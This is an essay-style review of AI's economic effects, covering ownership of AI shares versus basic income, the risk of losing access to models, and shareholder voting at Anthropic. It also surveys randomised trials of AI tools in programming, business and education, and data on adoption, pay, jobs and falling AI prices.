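### Whether shares are safer

Shares are somewhat harder for a state to take away than a basic income, although a state that can stop a payment can also raise the tax on dividends, freeze shares or rewrite property law. A legislature can let a basic income shrink by not raising it with prices, whereas seizing shares requires a new law that courts can review. Wealthy shareholders may also oppose such a law, since it could threaten them too. A public fund has less of this protection because the state already holds the assets, and politicians can cut the payout without touching them, as they have in Alaska.

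The protection for individuals depends on their holding the same shares as everyone else. If citizens were banned from selling their shares, those shares would be a separate class that a hostile government could easily single out. Companies can also weaken a shareholder's claim without any change in the law, by retaining profits or issuing new shares to other people.

So shares add the most security under a government that wants to cut payments but still obeys its courts. They add little under one that ignores the law, or in Carvalho's unlikely worst case, where the owners of AI gain the power to seize other people's property. Kill switches might help then, but anyone with robot soldiers could presumably confiscate the switches as well as the shares.

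### How people can lose access

Someone who relies on broad access has a weaker claim than a shareholder or a recipient of basic income. A company can raise the price of a subscription, change what the model will do or close an account, and AI companies have already held back models they considered dangerous. Carvalho warns that these companies could cut off a disfavoured firm, or a whole country, from applications it needs.

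Sam Altman, who shares part of this concern, said in an August 2026 interview that he worried a few companies or people would control AI, partly because those most afraid of it would trade away too much liberty for safety (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). OpenAI's most powerful models were closed at the time, though it had released two open-weight models the year before. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had released no open-weight models.

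Open-weight models provide the most secure access, because their makers cannot take back a copy that someone has downloaded. A person who runs one on her own computer owns a tool outright, though she has no claim on anyone's profits. She still depends on the developer for a better version, which may be closed.

### Income without the means to act

Suppose a woman receives $50,000 a year in AI dividends, but a few companies control every advanced AI system and sell only narrow services. She is comfortable, but she may be unable to design a device for a disabled neighbour or build lessons for her children unless one of those companies allows it. Some advocates of guaranteed access describe this as a loss of agency, by which they mean the practical ability to start and carry out projects without a dominant company's permission.

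Someone who receives dividends from AI could spend them on AI tools, but advocates of access to tools argue that she may also need permission if companies or governments restrict the best systems for safety reasons. Her project may require a model, computing, data and robots together, and having only one of these would be of little use. Even if she can rent them all, she still depends on the suppliers. The advocates therefore propose that everyone should have a right to a basic amount of AI and computing. Large companies might buy up most of these rights if people could sell them, but preventing sales would require someone to monitor how people used their rights, which would also threaten their independence.

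How much this argument adds to the case for ownership depends on competition. People can use dividends to buy nearly everything a right of access would provide if several companies sell good models and other models are free to download, but not if one company controls the best model and chooses its customers. However, guaranteed access is a poor way to deal with safety restrictions, because a government that thinks a system is too dangerous to sell is unlikely to give it to everyone.

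### The case against purely private ownership

In *Collective ownership of AI*, Furendal (2024) considers whether private ownership of AI is objectionable in itself. He uses "collective ownership" to mean arrangements ranging from public funds that buy AI shares to nationalisation.

One argument is that AI companies built their models from an inheritance of text and images that belongs to everybody, much as landowners once fenced off common land. Thomas Paine argued in the eighteenth century that landowners owed everyone else compensation, which he proposed paying as a grant at age 21. Paying people for their own data would achieve little, since most people who sell theirs earn only $5 to $15 a month. Critics object that copying a web page, unlike fencing a field, leaves it there for others. Furendal responds that the companies used an opportunity that will not come again, because AI-generated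 text is now filling the web. But he concedes that the argument supports compensation, which a basic income could provide, and does not require changing who owns AI.

He also suggests that dividends would be easier to defend politically than taxes, because people who receive dividends look like owners collecting their due, while people who receive benefits can look like a burden on taxpayers. If he is right, dividends would last longer than a basic income of the same size, though he offers this as a possibility, without data.

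Other arguments concern democracy. A small number of people in AI companies make decisions that affect everyone, and the public can respond only from outside, through regulation. The political theorist Robert Dahl argued that the reasons for governing a state democratically also apply to businesses. His argument would justify public control of any large company, so it will persuade few people who do not already accept that conclusion.

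Furendal finds the argument from political power the most compelling. Rich companies can lobby, or threaten to invest elsewhere, until governments drop policies that voters want. Redistributing the profits would leave that power in place, and regulation might fail because the companies can block it. Public ownership would put elected representatives inside the company. But a company strong enough to block regulation could probably also block a law that takes some of its shares. The argument is therefore mainly a reason to act early, which *Position* also recommends for taxes on AI. Furendal also acknowledges that a small political elite could abuse collective ownership where the state is not democratic.

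### Dividends and votes

An ordinary share gives its owner a right to income and a vote on directors and other company matters, but a company can separate the two. Anthropic did so when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. It has five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each share the public buys carries one vote, but seven people control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). A separate trust elects most of the board. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that neither buying shares nor paying for a subscription would give people much control over the company's rules. The Irish Times (2026), in *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked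 about its unique structure?*, expects the company to lose billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market, so shareholders may also wait a long time for dividends.

Even where votes count equally, small shareholders have little reason to use them. Suppose someone owns $1,000 of shares in a company worth $1 trillion, and a better board would raise its value by 1%, or $10 billion. Her shares would gain $10 whether or not she voted, so studying the candidates for an hour would not be worth her time.

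Voting records fit this explanation. *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (Brav, Cain and Zytnick, 2019) covers votes at nearly all US shareholder meetings from 2015 to 2017. At the average company, only 12% of individual investors' accounts voted. Individuals voted 32% of their shares, compared with 80% for all shareholders, and those with larger stakes voted more often. In 2025, individuals voted 28% of their shares, according to *Data and Insights on Corporate Governance Developments* (Tae, Callan and Donowitz). *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that individuals voted 2 billion more shares in 2026. They also owned 6 billion more, so the rate probably rose only slightly.

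Technology has made voting easier without giving small investors much independent influence. The fund manager Vanguard lets investors in some of its funds choose a policy for voting their part of the fund's shares (Vanguard, 2026). The number taking part rose from 82,000 to 507,000 in a year, but participants held only $151 billion of roughly $4 trillion in eligible assets. By value, about two-thirds of their choices were to follow either the company board's recommendations or the fund's own policy. According to Governance Intelligence, ExxonMobil has tested standing instructions that let individuals vote automatically as its board recommends. This increases turnout but hardly challenges management.

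Small shareholders can influence company votes. An earlier abstract of *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* reported that they affected as many outcomes as the three largest fund managers did, and that they were more likely to vote against management when a company's shares had done badly. Such votes help discipline failing companies, but they would do little to stop a profitable AI company from acting against the public interest.

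Shareholders may soon find it harder to raise such issues. The SEC, the US stock market regulator, proposes in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) to abolish the federal rule on shareholder proposals and leave the matter to state law and each company's own documents.

A public fund could overcome low turnout by voting all its shares as a block. Suppose citizens own 20% of a company directly, 28% of those shares vote, and the votes split 60 to 40. The majority's lead is about 1% of all the company's shares. A fund holding the same 20% could put all of it behind one side. Its managers would then have the power that individual shareholders failed to use, so citizens would need some way to instruct or replace them. The same issue arises over who would vote the shares under US Senator Bernie Sanders's AI bill.

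## Experiments that gave people AI tools

Cheap access can spread AI's gains only if ordinary people benefit from using the tools. To test whether they do, researchers give a tool to some people at random and compare their results with those of people who don't get it. Because the groups are chosen at random, a clear difference in their results probably comes from the tool.

In the best-known early trial, in 2023, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, graders rated their work 18% better, and the gap between weaker and stronger writers shrank. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Programmers had to build a simple web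 server as fast as they could, and less experienced programmers were among those Copilot helped most.

Both trials used short tasks with a clear goal. Several later trials used longer, more open-ended tasks, and in some of them the people who were already performing better gained the most.

### Programmers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested more experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They did 246 tasks from those projects, and whether they were allowed to use AI was decided at random for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

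These developers knew their code very well, so they probably had little to learn from an assistant. Their tools, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are also long out of date. Still, they misjudged their own speed, which is a good reason to be cautious about the many estimates of what AI does for workers that come from asking the workers.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first group. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both margins of error were wide enough to include no effect.

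METR doesn't trust these figures and thinks they are probably too low. Developers had become reluctant to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction. The data therefore left out the developers who relied on AI most and the tasks it helped with most.

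In a later METR survey (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. AI probably does speed up experienced programmers by now, but these studies can't establish by how much.

### Small businesses and start-ups

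In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI advice helps with the many business problems that have no single right answer. They randomly chose which of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs got a business assistant that ran on GPT-4.

In the version later published in *Management Science*, the researchers could not detect any average effect on revenue or profit. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose to follow.

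In another trial, reported in March 2026, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning tested the effect of helping firms use AI. They studied 515 high-growth start-ups in a three-month online training programme and showed a random group of them how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. These firms found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Nielsen concludes in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that the main obstacle to profiting from AI is working out where it fits into a business, and that access to the tools matters less.

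*The Mapping Problem*, a commentary on the trial, reports that the start-ups that were already doing well did not gain more than the others. But the firms that received the information were concentrated near the top of the final results, so the information seems to have produced some big winners. An average of 1.9 times the revenue does not mean that a typical start-up nearly doubled its sales.

### Students

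Education researchers usually measure effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a trial the company ran in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 schools. Half of the classrooms used Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini app, in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, teachers set the goals and wrote opening prompts, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and teachers then led a discussion.

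Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. This sounds larger than it is, because the conversion implies that students in poorer countries typically advance by only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. The margin of error was also wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. All the teachers received the same day of training, so training alone cannot explain the difference. However, no classroom followed the same lesson plan of pair work and discussion without AI, so some of the gain could have come from the plan.

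Stronger students benefited much more than weaker ones. Google's estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a student who began one standard deviation above the average and about 0.06 for a student who began one below.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students at 18 Tennessee middle schools for two school years. The students were behind in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions. Students in randomly chosen grades spent those sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, where they could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with a click. Students in the other grades had their usual lessons, which at most of the schools included some mathematics software without an AI tutor.

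The programme raised scores by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. The implied gain for students who took part for a full year was 0.14, the figure that Khan Academy's founder stresses in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. But Oreopoulos and Low note that students gain about as much per hour from Khan Academy without AI. The trial therefore provides good evidence that regular practice raises scores, but very little that the AI tutor adds to the gain.

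Nearly all the students (96%) tried the tutor, but the median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open by default, which had no detectable effect on how often students wrote to it. But the programme cost only about $15 per student a year, compared with several thousand dollars for intensive human tutoring.

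### A university trial that found harm

The most discouraging result comes from the University of Maryland, which wanted to test its own AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. It added the assistant to the courses of 15 of 30 instructors, chosen at random, as Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results*. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues analysed the results for 2,379 students. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the assistant, and participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college.

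The assistant itself seems unlikely to have caused a drop this large. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students who had access ever used it, and about 40% of those used it only once. If the whole drop came from the students who used it, they would have had to lose an average of about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Instructors may have changed how they taught once they had the assistant. With only 15 instructors in each group, chance differences in teaching or grading could also explain much of the gap.

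The assistant also did little tutoring. By default it answered questions directly, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutors harm students, though it is better evidence that adding a chatbot to a course website doesn't help them.

A larger trial reached the opposite result. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,200 students in 55 classes, mainly in applied science and mathematics. Instructors designed their own AI tools with technical help from the researchers and were randomly assigned to introduce them immediately or a term later. Many built coaches that asked questions or tutors that set practice problems. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on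 whether the analysis counted each class or each student equally. Such exams are a better test of learning than course grades.

Li and colleagues credit the gains to letting instructors design the tools. They may be right, but their trial could not test this directly because no class received a tool designed by someone else. The trial in Sierra Leone is evidence against a strict version of their view, because every classroom there used the same Google product. In both trials, teachers built the AI into their lessons, which may matter more than who designed it.

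### How much help students should get

Students can also use an AI tutor to avoid the work they would learn from. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave tutor-style hints avoided this harm.

But restrictions do not always help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students prepare for an exam and paid them for good results. Access to an AI tutor raised their scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use it freely did better than those who first had to read on their own. The payment may explain the difference from the high school result, since it gave students a reason to use the tutor to learn.

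The quality of the tutoring is probably no longer the main obstacle. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor as they prepared for the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. AI and human tutoring led to equivalent gains, even though the AI tutors ran on simple prompts. An AI tutor can evidently teach someone who wants to learn, but the students in Tennessee mostly did not ask theirs anything.

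### Why some tools narrow gaps and others widen them

AI narrows gaps between workers when it supplies a skill that weaker workers lack. Someone who writes badly can send an AI draft almost unchanged, while a strong writer gains less because the draft may be no better than her own. Gaps can also narrow when AI advises professionals. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes a trial with 783 human tutors, in which an AI system suggested what to say during live mathematics sessions. Oreopoulos and Low report that the system raised students' mastery of topics by four percentage points, and that the least experienced tutors improved most.

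AI widens gaps when people need judgement to use it well. Suppose an assistant gives two shopkeepers the same ten suggestions, and each has time to try five. Five of the suggestions would each add $10 a week to profit, and the other five would each cost $10 a week. One shopkeeper picks four good suggestions and a bad one, and gains $30 a week. The other picks two good ones and three bad ones, and loses $10 a week. AI advice seems to have had this effect in Kenya.

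Better AI should reduce this problem. If nine of the ten suggestions were good, a shopkeeper who chose five at random would gain $40 on average, and one who chose as well as possible would gain only $10 more. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so a current assistant might do less harm to struggling businesses. But it might not help with problems the owner never thinks to mention.

In education, motivation and basic skills probably matter as much as judgement. Google suspects that the weaker students in Sierra Leone gained less because of poor reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation, none of which a more accurate model would fix. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences between groups of students, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out moderate ones. All of those students were already behind, so the trial could not test whether the tutor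 would have helped stronger students more.

Guidance and supervision seem to raise the average gain. The best evidence is the start-up trial, because the researchers varied information about how to use AI. But guidance does not necessarily narrow gaps. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned and led every lesson, and the stronger students still gained more. A government that wants cheap AI to help people who are behind should probably pay for training as well as subscriptions, and check who benefits.

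### When everyone has the tool

None of these trials tracked how the gains were divided among customers, workers and owners. A programmer who finishes a task 18% sooner may get a raise, a shorter day or more tasks. The experiments on businesses come closest to measuring income, because the people who used the tool also owned the firm. But higher revenue at a start-up does not mean higher pay for its employees.

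AI tools sometimes benefit the person who uses them but leave someone else worse off. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, describes a randomised trial in which teachers used AI for their own work. It saved them time, but their students felt less motivated to learn. Measuring only teachers' hours would have shown a productivity gain and missed the effect on students.

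Results for a few users may not hold once everyone has the tool. Suppose ten of a town's hundred bakeries get an AI tool that writes better advertisements, and their sales rise by a fifth because customers switch from the other ninety. A trial would show a large benefit, but if all hundred had the tool, the town might buy no more bread than before. If the tool instead cut the cost of baking, wide use would probably lower the price of bread, a gain for customers that a small trial could not detect.

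Some evidence suggests that AI can enlarge a market as well as shift sales between sellers. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied a Chinese shopping platform that made AI tools available to every seller in 2024. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan, they compared those that adopted the tools with similar ones that did not. Monthly sales rose by 52% among the adopters, and the smallest firms had the largest percentage gains. In product categories where buyers and sellers had lacked good information about each other, existing firms sold more and new firms entered. Sellers chose whether to adopt the tools, so this was not a randomised trial, but a second statistical method that tries to correct for this gave similar results.

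A firm that builds its work around AI may also lose some of the gain later. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard warns that companies that commit to one AI provider too early may become locked in. The provider could then raise its prices, but a three-month trial would end too soon to record this.

Small trials can also understate what AI will eventually do. The start-ups benefited from learning how other firms had reorganised, but many such lessons will emerge only after a tool has been widely used for some time. Good trials may be difficult to run by then, since METR already struggles to find programmers who will work without AI. Researchers will have to rely more on records of ordinary use, such as those from a company that introduced an AI assistant to its customer-support agents in stages.

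## What records of AI in use show about adoption, pay and prices

Researchers can use surveys, payroll data and company records to trace a gain from the worker who uses an AI tool to her pay and her employer's output and prices. These sources cover many more people than the trials did, but the workers and firms in them choose for themselves whether to use AI.

### Who uses AI at work

More than half of American employees use AI in their jobs, but only about one in six uses it every day. The August 2026 figures in the table come from the polling company Gallup, and the earlier ones come from two of its articles by Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

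| US employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| At least a few times a week | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% |

Figures for firms are much lower. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* put the share at about a quarter by December 2026. The Census count treats all firms equally, whatever their size, and large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the share at 18% of firms around the end of 2025, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Many people also use AI that their employer has not adopted. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*,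 reports that about 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025.

The reported share of firms using AI rose from around 9% in mid-2025 to 18% at the end of the year, but some of that increase comes from a change in the survey question. The Federal Reserve (2026) points out that until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks about use in any business function, such as marketing or accounts.

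AI use varies a good deal by occupation and sex. In Gallup's August 2025 survey, 76% of employees in technology used AI at work, and office-based employees used it more than frontline ones. Danish workers use AI about as much as Americans do. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* that women in Denmark were about 12 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used it for work. The gap was 5 points where employers encouraged AI use.

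### Having a tool and using it

The Danish surveys separate access from use unusually well because Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers about their own use of chatbots and about what their employers had done. In late 2024 they collected answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots are likely to be useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development.

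Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one for work, according to the updated results in Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). The share was 57% where employers only provided a chatbot, 69% where they only offered training, and 76% where they only encouraged use. Where employers did all three, 93% of workers had used a chatbot and 28% used one daily, compared with 7% daily where employers did nothing.

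Paying for an AI tool seems to increase its use less than telling workers they are welcome to use it. That makes sense, because anyone can open a free chatbot in a browser, so a licence adds little. Employers did not choose these policies at random, and firms that encourage AI may have staff who are keener to use it. But firms' age, size and productivity explained very little of the difference between those that encouraged AI and those that didn't, and the pattern held after adjusting for these factors and for workers' detailed tasks.

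### From faster work to finished products

The best-known evidence on output comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. This let them compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies based on what the company's most successful agents had said in past conversations. Agents who had it resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices gained most, while the most skilled agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

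Programming data show the opposite pattern. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports an estimate by Daniotti and colleagues that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but all of the gain came from the experienced programmers. The tools probably explain the difference from the call centre. New support agents received the best agents' answers ready to send, whereas new programmers got code of uneven quality and had to spot the mistakes.

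Newer tools have had much larger effects on how much code people write. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

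Much less of this increase reached other people. Coding rose 180%, but projects rose only 50% and releases, the versions that developers publish for people to use, rose only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app stores, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total app use did not rise. Like the bakeries with better advertisements, some of the new apps may have taken users from others.

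*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company that ordered them to double their output with AI. They did so as measured by pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they go into the product. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, partly because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

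That fall understates the growth in pull requests that no person reviewed, because the total also rose. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there are now 310. About 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310, a ninefold increase. Automated AI review covered most of the gap, rising from 19% of pull requests to 84%. The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality may have held up, although some software faults take years to surface.

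Demirer and colleagues attribute the lost gains to the parts of the job that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value below 1 means they are complements. In the formula that Growiec and colleagues use to combine human work and software, an elasticity of 0.25 gives ω = 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. With equal weights and a fixed amount of human work, doubling the AI input would then raise output by 21%, and even unlimited AI would raise it by only 26%.

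If that estimate is right, the models predict that workers in software development still keep most of the income. That may change, because the elasticity describes a period when people did most of the testing, reviewing and releasing, and the firm with 802 developers has already handed some of the reviewing to AI.

### Pay

Denmark again has the best data on whether using AI has raised workers' pay. Humlum and Vestergaard could link each survey answer to official records of that person's pay and hours. People who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar people who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but the gap was just as large before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot be the reason.

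To get around this, Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. If users' monthly pay rose from $5,450 to $5,700 while non-users' pay rose from $5,000 to $5,250, both groups gained $250, so the estimated effect of AI would be zero. They found no difference in how the two groups' pay or hours had changed by December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect among daily users or people who said AI saved them more than an hour a day. Pay rules don't seem to explain this, because the result was much the same for teachers, whose unions negotiate pay centrally, and software developers, who negotiate their own.

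In the 2025 version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains were passed on to them as higher pay. Users reported saving 2.8% of their working hours on average. For someone who earns $60,000 a year, that time is worth $1,680, and the estimate implies a raise of about $50 to $118.

The payroll records alone do not establish a figure that low, because a pay rise of just under 2%, equal to about 70% of the time saved, would fit within the newer study's margin of error. The workers' own answers are stronger evidence for it. When asked, 97.7% of users said that AI had not affected their earnings, and the average reported effect was between 0% and 0.5%, depending on occupation and employer.

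The Danish study could not check whether owners kept the other 93% or more as extra profit, because its records of company finances stopped in 2022. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks, which suggests that employers got more work out of them. But nobody measured what that work was worth, and customers may have received some of its value as better service. Some of the reported time savings may not be real, since METR's programmers also thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

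Chatbot users who moved into a new occupation did see faster pay growth, 12 percentage points above that of other Danish workers. Chatbot users were also more likely than non-users to make such a move. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may help people into better jobs by supplying expertise they lack. That is plausible, especially as the moves were most common in IT support and office work, which do not require a licence or a long degree. But people usually change occupation because the new one pays better, so a fairer comparison would be with people who changed occupation without AI.

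All of these records end in 2024, before coding agents became common. They are good evidence that ordinary chatbots did little to raise pay in their first two years, but we can't infer much from them about the tools people use now.

### Jobs

The clearest warning sign in the job market is the fall in young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. The number of Americans aged 22 to 25 in these jobs fell by 16% between 2022 and 2025, according to research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen summarised in *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026). Employment of experienced workers in the same jobs held steady. The researchers blame AI, which they think is better at the simple tasks that beginners do.

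Others doubt this. Morgan Frank and colleagues found that conditions in these jobs had started to worsen before ChatGPT came out. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark and could check whether the firms that adopted AI were responsible. Young workers' share of employment changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged AI than at those that did not. Even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error, adoption could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of the total fall of about 0.6.

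Humlum and Vestergaard compare firms that had adopted AI with firms that had not, so their method would miss a fall in hiring that was equal at both. This could happen if employers everywhere stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to replace them soon. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause, alongside the wider economy.

Call centres are a likely place for AI to replace people. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported that the number of call centre workers worldwide had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries the company studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

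Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, reads the evidence differently. According to Fortune, he argues that AI should hit the Philippines and India first because so many people there do outsourced office work. Yet call centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025, nearly doubling to 2 million, and unemployment in both countries has kept falling. Both accounts can be true if companies are closing call centres in rich countries faster than they are opening them in the Philippines. Unemployment figures also don't capture lower pay, because a person who leaves a call centre for a worse-paid shop job is still employed.

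Neither account compares firms that use AI with firms that do not, so both are better evidence of timing than of cause. But they show why a productivity gain like the one Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured may not benefit workers. If each agent handles 15% more calls and the number of calls stays the same, the company needs 13% fewer agents.

### The falling price of AI

Buyers of AI have done much better than the workers who use it. The research group Epoch AI tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this price falls by about 47% every quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original price after a year.

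In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could match that score for 0.04 cents per question. Prices fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year for games and 16 to 19 for mathematics. They fall fastest when a level of ability is new, by a factor of about 75 a year, and slow to a factor of about 5 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up.

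*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that any fixed level of performance gets cheaper over time, but running the newest models has kept getting more expensive. A translator whose clients are happy with last year's quality benefits from the whole fall in price, while one who needs the latest model to keep up with rivals may end up paying more.

Test scores also leave out most of the cost of using AI for real work. Suppose a firm spends $10 on AI to draft a contract and $90 on a lawyer to check it. If the price of AI falls 13-fold, the total falls from $100 to about $91. The client could save much only if the firm trusts the draft enough to pay for less checking, which depends more on the AI's reliability than on its price.

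Roodman and Bye measure what buyers pay, so price cuts funded by investors look the same in their data as price cuts from cheaper technology. Subsidies probably do not explain most of a price decline this steep and long.

None of these studies follows the saving one step further, to the customers of the firms that buy AI.

### What the tools are worth to users

Economists can ask people who use chatbots directly what the tool is worth to them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated consumer surplus at $172 billion a year in March 2026 and $183 billion in July. They measured willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which someone would give something up. This measure suits free products because people already have them and pay no price that would reveal their value.

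Each person in the survey accepted or refused just one of seven possible sums, so nobody had to name a figure, which people find hard to do. The researchers then fitted a curve showing what fraction of users would refuse each amount. The median value is the amount half would refuse, and the average, $124.50 a month, is the area under the curve up to $500.

The average depends heavily on a few answers. The 12% who refused $500 account for about $60 of it (12% of $500), or nearly half, and nobody knows how much they would have wanted. If they had all wanted $1,000, the average would be about $60 higher. Since the survey spread some 1,900 people over seven amounts, only about 270 would have seen the $500 offer, and a little over 30 of them refused it. Some may have refused because they did not believe anyone would pay.

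The method also tends to give high values because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that willingness to accept is the right measure for something people already have. That is reasonable for measuring welfare, but it is a poor guide to what users would pay if companies ended their free versions. The question was also about losing every AI tool at once. Someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini, so the total measures the value of all AI tools to their users and would overstate the value of any one company's product.

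The trend is more reliable than the level, since any bias should affect each survey similarly. The median rose from $3.39 in July 2025 to $11.48 in March 2026. Between March and July 2026, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the value per user fell slightly, and the total value grew only because more people were using AI. Collis and Brynjolfsson's earlier estimate for 2024, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion of US revenue for the four main companies.

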